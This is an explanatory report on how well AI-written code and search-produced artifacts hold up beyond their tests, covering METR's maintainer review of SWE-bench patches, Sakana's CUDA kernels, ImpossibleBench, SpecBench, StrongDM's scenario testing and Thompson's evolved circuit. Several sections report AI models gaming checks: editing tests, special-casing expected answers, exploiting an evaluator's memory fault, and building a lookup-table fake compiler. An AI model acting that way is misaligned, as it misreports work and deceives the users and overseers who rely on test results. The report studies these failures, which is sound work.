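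Across the five models, the gap between the test pass rate and the maintainer approval rate was 34.9 percentage points before this adjustment and 24.2 after it, with a standard error of 2.7. It follows that the models passed the tests on about 58 per cent of issues and satisfied the maintainers on about 23 per cent, or 33 per cent after adjustment. METR says maintainers would not merge roughly half of the patches that pass. Calculated from these averages, the adjusted share they would not merge is a little lower, at just over two in five.

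The 68 per cent is itself uncertain because it comes from only 47 patches, and METR's error ranges do not include this uncertainty. By the usual formula for a sample of that size, the true figure could be from about 54 to 80 per cent. The adjusted gap would then be between roughly 16 and 29 points, so a gap remains even at the low end.

Applying one correction to both kinds of patch assumes that maintainers wrongly reject good AI patches as often as good human ones. That may not be true, because maintainers may have recognised some of the human patches, which were already part of their projects, and those patches had usually benefited from earlier feedback. METR therefore also asked how far each patch had progressed towards a version that the maintainer would accept. About 85 per cent of the human patches were at least 80 per cent of the way there, which suggests that many of the rejections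 of human patches were over minor details. When METR counted every patch that reached this mark as a success, the AI patches' success rate was still 23.8 points below their test score, before any adjustment, so objections to minor details cannot explain most of the gap.

### Why the maintainers said no

The maintainers gave one main reason for each rejection. Some patches did not fix the issue or had bugs in the fix. Others fixed it but broke something elsewhere in the project. The rest worked but were poor code, for example because they were long-winded or ignored the project's conventions.

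Better tests could in principle have caught the patches that did not work or broke other code, since their behaviour was wrong. Black-box tests do not measure code quality, because a clumsy patch and a clear one may give the same output for every input. The clumsy patch makes that part of the program harder for the next person to change. Better black-box tests could therefore close only part of the gap between the patches that pass and the patches that maintainers accept.

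The reasons for rejection changed as the models improved. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more of its patches that passed without fixing the issue. With Claude Opus 4, many patches that would once have failed the tests passed them but were poorly written. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly improved code quality. GPT-5 wrote noticeably worse code than the Anthropic models. METR found weak evidence that acceptance by maintainers was rising more slowly than test scores, but this evidence nearly disappears if only the models that were the best of their time are counted.

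The gap also varied by project, from 18.3 points for scikit-learn to 43.1 for pytest. One maintainer reviewed all the pytest patches, so it is unclear whether the project or just that maintainer has unusually high standards.

### One attempt, and older models

METR does not claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches. Each had a single attempt, whereas a human contributor can usually correct a patch after getting comments from reviewers. Better instructions might have prevented many of the style problems. The maintainers also reviewed the patches without continuous integration, the automatic system that normally runs a project's tests and style checks on every patch. However, METR helped the AI by telling maintainers to overlook the absence of tests that they would normally require.

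METR counted every patch that failed the grader as one that maintainers would reject. OpenAI's audit casts some doubt on this assumption, since it found many tests that fail correct patches. METR's own check was reassuring but small, with maintainers reviewing failed patches for 27 issues and finding a valid patch for only one of them.

The most important limit is the age of the models. Joel Becker, one of the researchers, pointed out that AI capabilities double every three to six months, so even large gaps close quickly, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. Nobody appears to have repeated the blind review with newer models. The closest comparison is FrontierCode, a benchmark that the AI company Cognition built with more than 20 maintainers from 36 projects and released in June 2026. Hyrax's *FrontierCode* (2026) reports that Claude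 Opus 4.8, the best model on the benchmark's hardest tasks, met the maintainers' standard on 13.4 per cent of them. A much newer model can therefore still fall well short of what maintainers want, but the result does not show whether METR's gap has narrowed, because these tasks are harder than the short fixes in SWE-bench.

Acceptance rates from real projects look far better. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) reports rates from 45 per cent for GitHub's Copilot to 83 per cent for OpenAI's Codex. But projects can accept a patch that no maintainer has examined. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), a study of agents' attempts to make programs faster, found that people who run an agent and accept its patch themselves usually do so within minutes and leave no review. In that study, large projects accepted 44 per cent of the agents' patches and small projects accepted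 64 per cent. *On Autopilot?* (2026) likewise found that most patches by a person working with an AI receive no explicit review before the project closes them.

Patches that maintainers accept can still be untidy. *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026) examined AI agents' refactoring patches, which are meant to make code clearer without changing what it does. Projects accepted 73.5 per cent of them, and many of these introduced new warnings from a standard tool that checks for bad style and likely mistakes, often while removing old ones.

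### Engineers who learn less

Maintainers can only catch such problems if they understand the code, and people who let an AI do the work may never learn to understand it. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested this in a randomized trial with 52 software engineers. The engineers were given two short tasks using Trio, a Python library for running several activities at once. None of them had used it before. Half could ask a chat assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

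The engineers with AI averaged 50 per cent on the quiz and the others 67 per cent, according to Anthropic, where Shen and Tamkin did the work. The widely quoted 17 per cent is the difference between these scores in percentage points. It may be slightly too high, because the trial's own figure is 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 per cent of the marks. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance.

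The two groups differed most on questions about finding faults in code. Engineers without AI had made more mistakes during the tasks and had to work out for themselves what was wrong, which gave them practice in the skill a reviewer needs.

How people used the assistant seemed to matter more than whether they had it. Four engineers who let it write everything averaged 39 per cent on the quiz. Seven who asked it only about concepts and wrote the code themselves averaged 65 per cent, close to the group without AI. Two who had it write the code and then questioned it about the result averaged 86 per cent. These groups are tiny, and the engineers chose their own approach, so the higher scores may reflect curiosity rather than how they used the assistant.

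Other trials had mixed results. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a trial by Contractor and Reyes with 211 participants, in which access to an assistant raised later scores on a test without AI. The gains again came mainly from people who used it to explain concepts. In another set of trials with 1,222 participants, people who had AI help performed worse once it was removed, mainly those who had asked for solutions instead of hints. I think this is fairly good evidence that handing over the whole task harms learning, but not evidence against using AI to explain things. Shen and Tamkin tested people minutes after the task, so their trial cannot show how much either group would remember months later. They expect the loss to be larger with agents, because using them takes even less thought than using a chat assistant.

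### Twice the patches for each reviewer

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's technical head asked them to use AI to double their output of pull requests (patches submitted for review) within a year. By April 2026 the average had risen from 21 to 44 pull requests per developer a month, and the company labelled about 90 per cent of them as written by AI.

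The number of patches grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many patches to review.

| Share of patches with | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| a written comment from a person | 39% | 21% |
| a review by an AI | 19% | 84% |

The share of patches with a comment from a person fell, but their number rose by about two-thirds because there were three times as many patches overall. The number that no person had reviewed rose roughly ninefold, and those patches were also longer than before. The company measured success by counting accepted patches, which did not reveal these changes.

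Developers withdrew accepted patches no more often than before, and they were no more likely to follow an AI patch with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues interpret this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that these signs appear within weeks and do not show how hard the code will be to maintain. They studied only one company, which was unusually keen on AI and set no limit on spending.

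Open-source AI projects show a similar pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that people reviewed about 80 per cent of patches with no trace of AI, and that the review rate for AI patches was typically about 8 percentage points lower. The difference disappears when every contributor is weighted equally, so a few very productive contributors probably cause it. For contributors who run fleets of agents, the review rate fell below 30 per cent.

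Direct evidence on later maintenance is still thin and mixed. He et al. cite a large study that found AI-generated code adds technical debt, and another that found developers rewrite agents' code more often than other code. They also cite a controlled experiment in which developers had no more trouble extending programs that others had written with AI help than programs written without it. These results may be compatible, because the programmers in the experiment worked alongside the AI and could still shape the code, while people have less influence over an agent's patch that nobody reads.

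### Believing that one has understood

More review would help only if reviewers understood what they approved. Diomidis Spinellis points out in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* that programming used to have a natural check, because a programmer who did not understand a piece of code usually failed to change it. When an AI writes the change and it passes the tests, a reviewer who has misunderstood it can still approve it.

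Reviewers may not notice this. People tend to believe they understand a mechanism much better than they do, which psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth. In the original experiments, students had to explain how devices such as sewing machines and can openers work, and knew less than they had thought. Spinellis suspects that the same happens with algorithms and program designs. He adds that AI-written code tends to look right even where it is wrong, and that people check less carefully when a machine makes the suggestion. His essay applies general psychology to code review and does not test reviewers, so the size of the effect is unknown.

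*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) surveyed 239 reviewers about how readily they would accept a patch without further explanation once it had passed its automatic checks. For refactoring, 146 were less willing if an AI had written the patch, and 21 were more willing. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79 per cent of developers said they used AI to understand patches or guide their reviews. This may work as well as it did for the engineers who questioned their assistant about Trio, but not if the AI gives a persuasive explanation that is wrong.

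Neither METR nor He and colleagues measured how many faults reviewers catch. METR's human-written patches show how often maintainers reject acceptable work, but not how often they accept faulty work. At the company He and colleagues studied, the share of patches reviewed by people fell by about a quarter while the rate of withdrawals stayed flat. Perhaps AI reviewers caught the faults that people had caught before, or people had never caught many of the faults that lead to withdrawals. An experimenter could find out by planting known faults in patches and counting how many each kind of reviewer reports.

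## GPU kernels that scored well by exploiting their tests

SWE-bench's grader accepted some bad patches because its tests were incomplete. A different problem arises when an AI makes many attempts at a task and the test contains a mistake. In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that wrote GPU kernels. These are the small programs that carry out a neural network's arithmetic on graphics processors. Within days, outsiders found that some of the system's kernels had exploited a fault in the code that checked them.

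### The speed-ups Sakana claimed

Sakana's system worked on 250 operations from KernelBench, a public set of tasks written in PyTorch, a library for building neural networks. Language models translated each operation into CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming its graphics processors, and then tried to make the CUDA version faster. Evaluation code ran every candidate, compared its output with PyTorch's and measured its speed. The system then gave the models up to five kernels that had passed, sorted by speed, and the models proposed new ones.

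In *The AI CUDA Engineer*, Lange, Prasad and colleagues (2025) reported that their system matched or beat PyTorch on 186 of the 250 tasks, with a median speed-up of 1.52 times on those 186. They claimed speed-ups of 50 times or more for a few operations, and the headline figure in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) was higher. They also released more than 17,000 kernels that they called verified.

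Other people then ran the kernels, and one measured a threefold slowdown, according to a TechCrunch report reposted as Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims that its AI can dramatically speed up*. Sakana credits a user called main_horse with helping to show that the system had found a memory fault in the evaluation code. In some cases the fault let a kernel avoid the correctness check, and an unchecked kernel can skip its work and finish almost immediately.

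Sakana admitted the problem and strengthened the code. Its chief executive, David Ha, said the real gains would be closer to 10 to 100 per cent, according to Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"*. That would make the kernels at most about twice as fast as PyTorch's.

Some of KernelBench's tasks were also flawed. METR had publicly warned about this six days before Sakana's announcement, and Sakana used the tasks unchanged. In some of them the output hardly varied with the input, so a kernel could skip much of the calculation and still pass. Lange, Sun and colleagues later ran a revised system on 200 of the tasks (*Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, 2025). Its average speed-up was 3.13 times, but this fell to 1.49 times when they excluded the flawed tasks. Some of the kernels that exploited their tests had appeared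 to be 50 to 120 times as fast as PyTorch.

A few fakes can badly distort an average. If 99 kernels are 1.5 times as fast as before and one fake seems to be 100 times as fast, the average is about 2.5, while the median is still 1.5. Sakana's original median was therefore more trustworthy than its headline figure, although it excluded the 64 tasks on which PyTorch was faster. With those tasks included, the median was 1.34.

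The system also found some real speedups. Lange and colleagues built a stricter benchmark with more varied inputs, and the system's best kernels still ran up to 2.5 times as fast as PyTorch on it. Some of the simpler kernels lost part of their advantage on input sizes not used in the search.

People who know the hardware can also spot fakes by comparing a kernel's speed with the processor's limits. A processor can do only so many calculations and move only so much data per second, so a kernel that beats those limits must be skipping something. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026) compares kernels with such limits, but its developers still caught agents distorting the timing or reusing earlier results, and had to add defences against both.

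### Searching until something passes

Reward hacking means raising a score without doing the task the score is meant to measure. It can happen without an intention to deceive, because a search keeps whatever scores best, including solutions that exploit errors in the scoring.

Suppose that 1 candidate in 1,000 is correct and 1 in 100 is wrong but passes. Among 100,000 candidates, 100 are correct and 1,000 are wrong but pass, so the share of passing candidates that are wrong is

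1,000 / (1,000 + 100) ≈ 0.91

About 10 of every 11 passing candidates are wrong, although the test rejects 99 per cent of the wrong ones. If a good programmer wrote the candidates and nine in ten were correct, only about 1 in 900 of those that passed the same test would be wrong. The probability that a passing candidate is correct therefore depends on who or what produced it.

In this example, the share of wrong candidates among those that pass stays the same however many the system tries. More search does make things worse when the system chooses the highest score. Suppose that honest kernels are common but at most twice as fast as PyTorch, while 1 candidate in 10,000 exploits the scoring and seems to be 100 times as fast. A fake wins whenever one turns up, and the chance of at least one among n candidates is

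1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^n

| Candidates tried | Chance that the winner is a fake |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% |

In a system like Sakana's, the first fake may also lead to others, because the models receive it as an example of a fast kernel.

The 3/n bound fails here because it assumes the artifact wasn't fitted to the tests, and choosing the best scorer from thousands of candidates selects for fit to the tests. More tests wouldn't expose a kernel that avoids the check, since it would pass them all.

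*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* measured how longer searches affect reward hacking. Agents tried to improve a public score, while the researchers kept a more realistic set of tasks hidden. In 73.8 per cent of the KernelBench experiments, the public score rose without any gain on the hidden tasks. As the agents went from 10 steps to 100, the rate of reward hacking rose from 26.4 to 57.8 per cent. These figures probably include some unintended fitting to the visible tasks, like that in Claude's C Compiler, as well as outright tricks. Asking the agents to criticise their own work reduced the rate in some kernel experiments but raised it in some other settings.

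Training can reward the same behaviour. *Kevin* (2025) describes early attempts to train small models to write CUDA kernels. The models often copied the PyTorch code they were supposed to replace. Correct kernels were so rare that these copies were probably the only answers to earn a reward, so training reinforced the copying. The developers switched to a more capable model, which produced correct kernels more often. Until they tightened the checks, it still sometimes rewrote only the easy operations and left the computationally demanding ones in PyTorch.

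### Tests that only a cheat can pass

Counting cheats is usually hard because somebody has to inspect every program that passes. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) solves this by using tests that contradict the specification. It takes tasks from SWE-bench and from LiveCodeBench, a set of shorter programming problems, and has an AI change their tests. For example, a changed test might require a function that recognises prime numbers to return false for 7. The models were told to follow the specification, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong, so a model that obeyed would score zero.

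GPT-5 passed 76 per cent of the SWE-bench tasks in which one expected answer was wrong, and 54 per cent in another version where the tests required two contradictory results. On LiveCodeBench tasks with one wrong answer, it passed only 2.9 per cent. The Claude models mostly cheated by editing the tests. OpenAI's models used a wider range of methods, including code that recognised a particular test and returned the expected answer.

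Some of the changed tests had faults that Zhong and colleagues had not intended. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) excluded 54 of the 348 SWE-bench tasks with one wrong answer because their test files were broken. These tasks make little difference to GPT-5's cheating rate, which would still be about 72 per cent on the other tasks even if it had cheated on all 54.

The models' behaviour depended heavily on their instructions. The strictest prompt reduced GPT-5's cheating from 92 to 1 per cent on the contradictory LiveCodeBench tasks, but only from 66 to 54 per cent on the contradictory SWE-bench tasks. Letting GPT-5 end the task by asking for human help reduced the SWE-bench rate to 9 per cent, but this option reduced Claude Opus 4.1's cheating much less. With a loose prompt, a model may reasonably guess that the tests show what the user wants, so not every pass in that setting was dishonest.

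Results for newer models are mixed. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of an Anthropic model card, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 cheated on 45 per cent of another set of impossible coding problems, or 37.5 per cent when the prompt discouraged cheating. The rates for the later Claude Mythos Preview were 37.5 and 20 per cent. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) examined five sets of agent tasks and found that cheating generally increased with each release, then fell with GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. The researchers did not give every model the same access to the internet or to the history of the code, so some of the differences may arise because some models had more opportunity to cheat.

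A low cheating rate on one benchmark is also weak evidence about other tasks. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested models on 21 games with planted loopholes, and a model's cheating rate in one setting did not predict its rate in another.

### Tests the maker cannot see

The usual remedy is to hide some of the tests from the model. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, successful cheating fell almost to zero, as one would expect, since a model cannot guess which wrong answer a hidden test requires. But the models also solved fewer of the ordinary tasks.

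Hidden tests can reveal failures that visible ones miss. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) asked agents to build 30 programs, from a reader for a simple data format to an operating system kernel. The visible tests checked one feature at a time, and the hidden ones combined features that the specification already required. The programs passed nearly all the visible tests but often did much worse on the hidden ones. One database passed every visible test but only 35 per cent of the hidden ones, because its features did not work together.

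In the most extreme case, an agent had to write a C compiler. It ran the visible test programs through GCC, stored their outputs in a table and wrote a fake compiler that looked up the answers. The fake passed 97 per cent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The same search had already produced a real compiler, which passed 53 per cent of the visible tests and 43 per cent of the hidden ones, but discarded it because the fake scored higher.

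The gap between visible and hidden scores tended to grow with the size of the program, and longer searches did not reliably close it. Adding visible tests that combined features reduced the database's gap from 35 points to 9 but widened the C compiler's by 25. Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking. That label seems too broad to me, because they found few deliberate exploits, and an honest programmer who lacked the skill for the task could also write features that fail in combination.

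Hidden tests can also guide a search for better agents. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let a system rewrite a research agent's code and keep a new version only if it did better on data the agent had not seen. On kernel tasks not used for selection, reward hacking fell from 55 to 32 per cent, compared with 39 per cent for an agent designed by people, although reducing it was not a goal of the search. However, the result comes from one main run, and the researchers work for Weco AI, which developed the agents.

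### StrongDM's software factory

StrongDM, which makes software for controlling who can use a company's systems, relies on hidden tests instead of having people read its AI team's code. Its chief technology officer, Justin McCarthy, leads a team of three whose rules forbid people to write or review code. McCarthy (2026), in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, calls this arrangement a software factory. People provide specifications and scenarios, and agents write the code and revise it until the results are good enough.

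StrongDM's AI team started in July 2025 and soon ran into reward hacking. Agents wrote functions that just returned "true", which is enough to pass a narrow test. They could also rewrite any test stored with the code. The team switched to scenarios, which describe something a user wants to do from start to finish. It often keeps these outside the codebase. *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software* (Willison, 2026) compares this to hiring an outside team to test the product aggressively. Willison saw a demonstration when he visited StrongDM in October 2025.

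Much of StrongDM's software uses language models, so it may respond differently each time it runs. The team therefore measures "satisfaction", the share of all runs through all scenarios that would probably satisfy the user, instead of recording a pass or fail. A language model judges the runs.

An average like this can be high even when the software fails in the cases that matter most. Suppose 1 run in 1,000 involves a dismissed employee who must lose access immediately. A product that gets this wrong every time can still score 99.9 per cent. McCarthy does not say whether the software must always pass certain scenarios.

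StrongDM's product has to work with other companies' services, so the team had agents build replicas of six of them, including Slack and Google Docs. Willison explains that the agents worked from public documentation. They aimed for full compatibility with popular client libraries, the code that programs use to connect to the real services. The team can run thousands of scenarios an hour on the replicas and simulate failures that would be dangerous to cause in a real service.

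### When the builder and the judge make the same mistake

Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* objects that the same kind of AI builds the product and judges whether it works. Human testers are useful partly because their assumptions differ from the programmer's, and this difference shrinks when one model does both jobs.

Suppose the product fails in 1 scenario out of 100. If the judge overlooks 1 failure in 20 and its mistakes are independent of the product's, an undetected failure occurs in 1 scenario out of 2,000. If the judge shares every misunderstanding that caused a failure, it overlooks them all, and undetected failures occur in 1 scenario out of 100. The true rate probably lies between the two, as it did for the separately written programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment.

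The replicas may share the same errors. Suppose Slack's documentation does not make clear whether removing someone from a workspace also logs them out on their phone, and the model assumes that it does. The product and the replica may both rely on that assumption, and the judge may accept the result. Every scenario would then pass, even though a dismissed employee could still read messages in the real Slack.

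The client libraries provide some independent evidence, because the team's agents did not write them. But a library mainly shows how to send requests and read replies, and may show nothing about what happens on the phone. A better check would be to run some of the scenarios on both the replica and the real service, which is differential testing with the real service as the oracle. McCarthy does not mention doing this.

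AI judges can still be useful. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) found in *EvilGenie* that a language model recognised clear cases of reward hacking very well, and that hidden tests added little. Zhong and colleagues found that AI monitors caught 86 to 89 per cent of the cheating on LiveCodeBench tasks but only 42 to 65 per cent on the more complex SWE-bench tasks. StrongDM's products are probably closer to the SWE-bench tasks.

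The scenarios may also gradually stop working as held-out tests. McCarthy writes that they drive the agents' work, and Willison describes agents constantly running them during development. Even if the agents never see a scenario's text, they can fit the code to its results over many rounds. Srikanth and colleagues guarded against a similar problem by testing their final agents on benchmarks they had never used to choose which version to keep. StrongDM could likewise reserve some scenarios for a single use before each release.

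McCarthy and Willison give no figures for defects, security incidents or customers' experience, so their accounts provide no independent evidence of how well the software performs in use. Stanford Law School adds that no industry standard sets a minimum satisfaction score. However, StrongDM has published the code of one program, about 32,000 lines long, that stores agents' conversations and results. Outsiders could test it, as Regehr did with Claude's C Compiler.

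## Circuits that work and that nobody can explain

StrongDM's agents tested their software on replicas, which may differ from the real services. In 1996 Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, avoided that problem by using an automatic search that tested every candidate circuit on a real chip. The search produced a circuit that worked perfectly on that chip. But the circuit depended on the chip's temperature and on physical effects that do not appear in any circuit diagram, and Thompson never managed to explain it completely.

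### A search on a real chip

Thompson used a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose circuit changes when a computer loads new settings into its memory. The chip has 64 rows of 64 cells, and the settings determine what each cell computes and how it passes signals to its four neighbours. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes a search limited to one corner of the chip, with 10 × 10 cells. Configuring this corner takes 1,800 bits, so there are 2^1800 possible settings, a number with 542 digits.

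The circuit had to distinguish two tones, one of about 1 kHz (1,000 cycles a second) and one of about 10 kHz, by outputting a steady 5 volts for one and a steady 0 volts for the other. This is easy with a clock to time the input against, but Thompson provided neither a clock nor any other component outside the chip. Each cell passes on a signal in less than 5 billionths of a second, so even a chain of all 100 cells would delay it by less than half a microsecond, while one cycle of the slower tone lasts 1,000 microseconds. Many people thought the task was impossible.

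The search imitated natural selection. It started with 50 random strings of 1,800 digits, loaded each string onto the chip and scored the resulting circuit. The next generation consisted of the best string, unchanged, and 49 new ones. The program made these from the better strings, often by combining two of them, and changed an average of 2.7 digits in each. Thompson ran the search for 5,000 generations, or about 250,000 tests. At five seconds per test, that took roughly two weeks.

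Each test played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order. An electronic device added up the output voltage during each burst, and the score was proportional to

|k1 · (total for the 1 kHz bursts) − k2 · (total for the 10 kHz bursts)|

A circuit therefore scored well if its average output differed greatly between the two tones. Thompson chose the constants k1 and k2 so that a circuit that just copied its input to its output would score zero. When he left them out, small measurement effects gave these circuits a positive score, and the search got stuck on them.

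In the first generation, the best circuit produced 5 volts whatever the input. After 220 generations, the best one mostly copied its input. From about generation 4,100 on, the output had no errors visible on an oscilloscope.

### Other temperatures and other silicon

During the search, the chip's temperature had stayed within about 5 °C of 31 °C, and the finished circuit worked perfectly throughout that range. When Thompson heated the chip to 43 °C with a 60-watt light bulb, the output for the 10 kHz tone sometimes dropped to 0 volts. He then cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening the laboratory windows on a breezy evening, and the output for the 1 kHz tone sometimes jumped to 5 volts.

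In tests at other input frequencies, the output at 31 °C was a steady 0 volts below 1.6 kHz and a steady 5 volts above 4.5 kHz, and it switched back and forth in between. Heating the circuit raised the upper limit past 10 kHz, and cooling it brought the lower limit below 1 kHz. The circuit had no clock, so it could time its input only by the electrical properties of its components, which vary with temperature.

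Thompson also loaded the final population into another region of the same chip, where the best circuit's score fell by about 7 per cent. If its output was always either 0 or 5 volts, it was wrong about 3.5 per cent of the time. That error rate is probably too high for decoding data from a telephone line, the use Thompson suggested for such a circuit. But another circuit in the population came within 0.1 per cent of a perfect score in the new region, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance.

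The best circuit also did worse on a second chip of the same type. In *On Evolvable Hardware*, a review of such experiments, Gordon and Bentley conclude that the design was not portable to another chip or even to another part of the same one. Chips of the same type differ slightly in delays and other electrical properties. Engineers normally design circuits to tolerate these differences, but the search had tested its candidates on only one small area of one chip.

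### Cells that were connected to nothing

Thompson next worked out which of the 100 cells the circuit needed. He traced the wires back from the output and found that about half the cells had no path to it. He then had a program fix the output of one cell after another at 0 or 1, leaving it fixed if the circuit still worked just as well. Only 32 cells turned out to be necessary.

A few of the cells the circuit needed had no path to its output. Holding some of these cells' outputs constant caused only stray pulses or a short delay, but doing this to one of them severely disrupted the circuit, even though no other cell used its output. Thompson suspected that these cells affected their neighbours through the shared power supply or through electromagnetic fields.

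An engineer would normally rule out such effects from the start. She divides a circuit into parts that she can understand separately and restricts how they influence each other. In most digital circuits, for example, a clock makes each part wait until the voltages have settled at 0 or 1. These restrictions leave much of what transistors can do unused, but they let her calculate how the whole circuit will behave.

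Thompson's search used only the score, so it tended to keep random changes that improved the output, whether the improvement came through a wire or through a disturbance in the power supply. A circuit lost no points for relying on the peculiarities of that area of the chip, because every test took place there. Unlike the fake GPU kernels, Thompson's circuit did the task, but only under conditions close to those of the tests.

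### What months of analysis explained

Thompson and his colleague Paul Layzell later spent months trying to find out how the circuit worked, according to Gordon and Bentley. They began by treating the cells as ordinary logic gates, although they knew this was only partly accurate. The resulting diagram had three parts, all of which contained feedback loops, which are paths from a cell's output back to its own input.

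The diagram showed that whenever the input goes high, the first two parts of the circuit stop all activity within 20 nanoseconds, and the third just holds the output steady. Yet the output is correct within 200 nanoseconds after the input drops again. The circuit must therefore somehow measure how long the input was high (about 50 microseconds for the faster tone and 500 for the slower one), even though nothing in it seemed to happen during that time.

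Thompson and Layzell checked this in several ways. The chip's power consumption fell to its idle level while the input was high. They monitored at least one signal in every feedback loop and saw no activity. They used two cells to build a detector for extremely short pulses, and it detected none. They also simulated the circuit digitally and rebuilt it from separate chips, but neither version could distinguish the tones.

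They got further by studying the circuit's ancestors. The first ancestor to respond to the tones produced one of two oscillations when the input dropped, depending on how long the input had been high. Its immediate predecessor had the same logic diagram but always oscillated at the same rate. The two differed only in details such as the source of an input that a cell did not use.

From this they worked out most of an explanation. The length of the high period leaves some trace in the first part of the circuit, and this affects how that part starts to oscillate when the input drops. The other two parts turn this difference into a steady output, a step Thompson and Layzell could reproduce in a simulation. They could also explain the unconnected cells. These lay beside or on the path of the signals from the first part and slightly changed the timing of those signals. Changing the same delays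 in the simulation caused similar errors.

They could not explain the trace itself. They ruled out heat and hidden pulses, and guessed that some unknown part of the chip was slowly storing or losing electric charge. This was the only major step that remained a mystery, although the circuit is famous for being inexplicable.

Their partial explanation was still useful. Some circuits with feedback loops work normally for a long time and then suddenly behave differently, which a five-second test is very unlikely to reveal. Thompson and Layzell found that each input cycle returns the circuit's logic to the same state, which makes such a change very unlikely. Getting similar assurance from testing alone would have required a very long test. But they did not know what stored the trace, so they could not predict whether it would change as the chip aged.

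### Several chips at once

Thompson proposed to solve the problem with better tests, scoring each candidate on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages. He later tried this with five chips, starting from the final population of the original experiment. The conditions he considered were temperature, power supply, manufacturing differences, packaging, nearby electronics, the load on the output and the position on the chip. Gordon and Bentley report that some robustness evolved in four of five cases.

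Thompson chose these conditions because changing them had affected the original circuit. Even if each of the seven had only two extreme settings, there would be 128 combinations, far more than five chips can cover at once. He acknowledged that no experiment could include every combination, but hoped that a generally robust circuit would be easier to evolve than one specialised for each chip.

A list of test conditions includes only those somebody has thought of. Thompson's list left out age, although transistors also change as they get older, sometimes over years. Knowing how a circuit works can suggest conditions to add. Once an engineer knows that a circuit measures time by the electrical properties of its components, she can test everything that might alter those properties before it causes a failure. She does not need a complete explanation to do this. Thompson understood why temperature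 mattered long before he and Layzell began their analysis.

Silva and Floriano (2009), in *Evolution of Robustness in an Electronic Design*, describe a further experiment by Thompson and Layzell, published in 2000. Every candidate circuit ran on four chips at once, and its overall score was the lowest of the four, so it could not make up for failing on one chip by doing well on the others. The score also penalised circuits whose output kept switching during a single tone.

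This time the search could also use a clock that ticked 6 million times a second, and the resulting circuit used it. The clock ticks about 300 times while the input is high for the faster tone and 3,000 times for the slower one, almost regardless of temperature. Silva and Floriano report that the circuit worked nearly perfectly and withstood changes in temperature. Thompson and Layzell had added both the clock and the varied conditions, so the result does not show how much each contributed.

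Silva and Floriano also write that nobody can explain exactly why this circuit works, but Gordon and Bentley report that a standard digital simulation reproduced its behaviour exactly. The circuit therefore no longer depended on physical effects that the simulator left out, although Thompson and Layzell had not required this. An engineer could predict its output for new inputs by simulating it, even if she could not explain simply how it worked.

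A circuit could also adapt after it leaves the laboratory. NASA Tech Briefs (2004) describes electronics that could redesign themselves during space missions, where temperatures may fall below −220 °C or rise above 470 °C. This could help in conditions that nobody had tested on Earth, but each new design would then need testing in space. Gordon and Bentley cite NASA researchers who considered the method unrealistic for critical spacecraft controls because nobody could yet validate the results, and who worked on sensors instead.

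### Designs found in simulation

A search can also test its candidates in a simulation. The candidates then cannot depend on the peculiarities of one chip, which the simulation does not include, but they can depend on the simulation's errors. Gordon and Bentley describe circuits that John Koza and his colleagues evolved in a widely used simulator. The researchers could not build many of these circuits because the designs relied on extremely high currents that the simulator allowed. The simulator also assumed a temperature of exactly 27 °C, so the search did not favour circuits that would work at other temperatures.

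Researchers at the Electrotechnical Laboratory in Japan forbade feedback loops in their circuits. Without loops, the final output did not depend on the exact speed of the components, so a circuit that worked in simulation also worked on the chip. The restriction excluded circuits like Thompson's. Adrian Stoica and his colleagues tested some candidates in each generation on hardware and others in simulation, which favoured designs that worked in both.

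Simulation is especially useful when scientists know the physical laws but cannot work out a good design by hand. Traditional antennas come in a few regular shapes, because the interactions between the parts of an irregular one are too complicated for a designer to follow. Evolutionary searches have found irregular antennas that work well in practice. When Gordon and Bentley wrote about them, one was being tested to qualify for flight on an upcoming NASA mission.

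Karahan, Sengupta and colleagues at Princeton applied a similar idea to radio-frequency chips in a 2024 paper in *Nature Communications*. These chips contain patterns of metal that guide and combine radio signals. Engineers usually build the patterns from familiar shapes. The Princeton researchers trained a neural network on simulations to predict how a pattern would affect the signals. A search could then try many patterns and find a suitable one within minutes. The researchers also had chips made and measured them. The patterns look random, and Sengupta has said that people cannot really understand them.

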